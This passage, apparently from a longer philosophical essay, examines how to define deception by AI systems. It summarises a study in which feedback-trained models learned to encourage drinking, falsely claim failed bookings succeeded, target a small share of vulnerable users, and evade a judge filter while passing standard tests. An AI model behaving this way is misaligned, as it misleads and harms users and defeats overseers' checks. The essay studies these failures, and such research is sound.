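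If a company chose between these chatbots by such ratings, it would have no reason to drop or prefer the one that misled people. If it kept that chatbot, the misleading would persist without being selected for, like falsehood in the case of the noisy cars. But ratings from 24 students can't rule out a modest preference, and people might behave differently over months of use. The sycophancy in this study came from instructions in a system prompt, not from selection, so if the chatbot had the function of endorsing misconceptions, that function was designed.

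Replies that prolong a conversation often contain nothing false. A question can keep someone talking, and Pang and colleagues suggested that a provocative remark can too. But a companion chatbot might tell a user that it will be lonely if he leaves. If people stay because they believe this, and the company keeps the version that made them stay, misleading them is part of why the chatbot still says it (assuming it doesn't get lonely). People who use Chai's app to talk with fictional characters, however, may take the line as part of a story. If they would stay just as long with a notice on the screen that the character has no feelings, the line doesn't work by misleading them.

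Of these habits, false claims of success are the most likely to have the function of misleading users. Users want the work they ask for to be done, so they don't welcome an admission of failure, and they often can't tell whether the work is finished.

### What simulated users taught a model

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from users simulated by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations and the simulated users rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to reply more like it had in the highest-rated conversations and less like it had in the lowest-rated ones, and used the new model in the next round.

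| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful habit, such as drinking | To encourage the habit |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the dangers |
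| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none except in some conversations about risky actions. The same pattern appeared in several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

The booking setting closely resembles the invented agent case. The simulated users couldn't see that the tool had failed, and they tended to give poor ratings to replies that mentioned an error. Claims of success therefore did well largely because users couldn't tell they were false. But the study had no comparison in which users could see the failure, so a more pleasant tone may also have helped.

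The model also learned evasions. For example, it tried to discourage the user with a question like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The question need not contain a falsehood. Artiga and Paternotte's first definition counts it as deceptive if its function is to keep the user from learning about the failed booking. Their later definition also requires that it create or maintain a false belief, perhaps that nobody has tried to book yet.

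In the therapy setting, the researchers then varied how many users rewarded replies that supported a harmful habit. They described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when the first group made up just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

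But a reply can manipulate people without misleading them. A man who wants permission to drink may approve of a reply that gives it, without believing anything new. Encouraging drinking has the function of misleading people only if they approved because of a false belief, such as that drinking was good for them. Krstić once meant to define deception as a kind of manipulation, but he writes in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) that arguments by Artiga and Paternotte and by the philosopher Don Fallis changed his mind.

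The researchers tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to each round of training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training often reduced the bad behaviour, but none of the four versions they compared was clearly best. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge had become part of the selection process. It removed the lies it could recognise, while users still gave poor ratings to honest admissions of error, so evasions had the advantage.

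Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the training. When only 2 per cent of users in the therapy setting rewarded bad behaviour, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Safety data improved some scores without removing the behaviour.

These experiments show what users' approval can favour when a developer trains a model on it, provided that real users resemble the simulated ones in the relevant ways. They don't show what deployment does by itself, because a small success in one round of training changes the model used in the next, and successes don't build up this way when the model is frozen.

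An A/B test could still favour a version that had already learned to manipulate a few people. If the version raises approval from 50 to 90 per cent among 2 per cent of users and makes no difference to the rest, average approval rises by 0.8 percentage points. With about 31,000 users per version, that gain is twice the standard error of the comparison, so a large company could easily detect it and release the version without learning where the gain came from.

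### Who has to benefit

Biologists commonly require that a deceiver gain from the deception, and many also require that the victim lose. Skyrms defines a deceptive signal as one that carries misinformation and systematically benefits senders while harming receivers. By this standard, a chatbot's false reassurance would not be deceptive if it systematically helped nervous people pass their driving tests.

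Artiga and Paternotte reject both requirements. White lies often help the person who hears them, and in an experiment by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy, some people told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else much more. Artiga and Paternotte know of no animal deception that harms the deceiver, so they imagine an animal that spots a new kind of predator and gives the alarm call for a different one. The others flee in a way that doesn't quite suit the danger but is better than staying put. The caller draws attention to itself, but the habit spreads because it saves the caller's relatives.

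*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a good reason to require a benefit to the sender. The requirement separates signals that something has optimised to mislead from those that merely happen to mislead once. But the post defines a reward mechanically, as whatever makes a signal happen more often. A functional definition already includes such a reward, since selection for misleading people makes misleading replies more common or helps them last.

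*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) still requires deception to benefit the system, but does not require the system to intend it. On its definition, a system's signal is deceptive if a person forms a belief that conflicts with the system's own, acts reasonably on it, and thereby brings the system an actual or potential gain. This excludes hallucination, in which a model produces nonsense or misreports its sources without gaining anything from what people do next. Unlike a functional definition, this one requires the system to have something like a belief, and it can count a person as deceived when her belief is true and the system's is false.

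Godfrey-Smith's definition of function also brings in a benefit, because it requires an item's function to have helped the larger system that contains the item. Suppose that the agent's false reports earn high ratings at first but lose the company customers a month later. If the larger system is the model version, and ratings decide which version stays in service, then misleading people helps the version and can be a function of the reports. But if the larger system is the company's business, misleading people harms it and can't be their function. Griffiths's definition leaves the type of system open, so it could allow both conclusions.

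Garson's theory doesn't require this choice. For misleading to be its function, a disposition to give false reports only has to last longer or multiply more than its rivals because it misleads people, whatever its effect on the company. "Benefit" in this sense doesn't require the model to have interests, just as it doesn't require a gene to have them. The user's gain or loss matters only when it affects selection, as when people abandon an agent after discovering that it never did the work.

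### Definitions that require something like belief

Some philosophers think that a history of selection for misleading people is too little for the most worrying kind of deception. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a paper still in progress in 2026, proposes that a system strategically deceives someone if and only if:

1. Its behaviour causes the person to believe something false, or keeps them from believing the truth.
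2. The system has a belief-like state that represents the truth.
3. It behaves this way because of a desire-like state, aimed at the person's having the false belief (or lacking the true one), and a belief-like state that represents the behaviour as a way to bring this about.

The belief-like and desire-like states can be very simple. Together they must produce behaviour that tends to achieve the desired result if the belief is true, and different combinations of them must produce different behaviour. A thermostat qualifies because it turns the heating on or off according to both the measured temperature and the target, but an alarm call that always triggers the same flight response doesn't. Thormann also requires the states to have functions in the historical sense, so both approaches depend on a history of selection, learning or design.

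Thormann mainly argues that definitions based on behaviour alone fail to separate deception from error. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums that a standard seahorse emoji exists, although none does. When a user asks for a source, it links to a forum post and convinces her. Definitions by the philosophers Christian Tarsney and Leonard Dung could count this as deceptive, because the reply moves her away from what she would believe if she were well informed, and may win the model a good rating. Thormann thinks the reply is a mistake rather than deception, because it agrees with the model's own belief-like state.

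A functional definition can treat a source link that misleads someone as a mistake without looking inside the model. If training favoured linking to sources because the links convinced people of answers that were mostly true, then misleading people isn't the function of linking. A definition based on what happens inside the model can give the same verdict here, but the two approaches disagree about other cases.

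| Case | Is its function to mislead? | Is it strategic deception for Thormann? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact that the model learned from its training text | No | No |
| A fixed habit of claiming success after failure, which selection favoured because people believed the claims | Yes | No |
| The same habit, but the model adjusts each claim to what the user is likely to believe | Yes | Yes, if belief-like and desire-like states of the right kind produce the claims |
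| Misleading praise from a model with a belief-like state that every user's idea is brilliant | Yes, if selection favoured the praise because it misled people | No |
| A lie that a model works out to win an unfamiliar game | Yes, if it has an intention or a derived function of this kind | Yes, if the right states produce it |

Thormann compares trained sycophancy to an opossum that plays dead whenever it is afraid. The opossum fools predators, but it may not represent what they believe. A functional definition counts the opossum as a deceiver for the same reason it counts the firefly as one.

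The model that targeted 2 per cent of users is harder to classify. It fitted its replies to the listener, which is some evidence that it had states representing what listeners will accept. But it might instead have had two fixed habits, each with its own trigger. Williams and colleagues also let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning nearly always described harmful replies as good for the user, though it often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own supposed benefit. Such text may not reflect what produced a reply, so it doesn't settle the question either.

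Looking inside models may eventually help. Thormann cites experiments in which researchers replaced activity associated with lying with activity associated with honesty, and the models then answered honestly. It remains unclear whether models also represent what their replies will lead a listener to believe, and whether such representations drive deceptive answers. Thormann suggests searching for them at the end of a deceptive answer and testing whether disrupting them makes the model worse at deceiving.

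Thormann argues that systems with these states are more dangerous because they can tailor a deception to each listener. That is plausible when listeners differ in what they know or can check. But when nobody can see that a booking has failed, a system that always reports success will fool nearly everyone.
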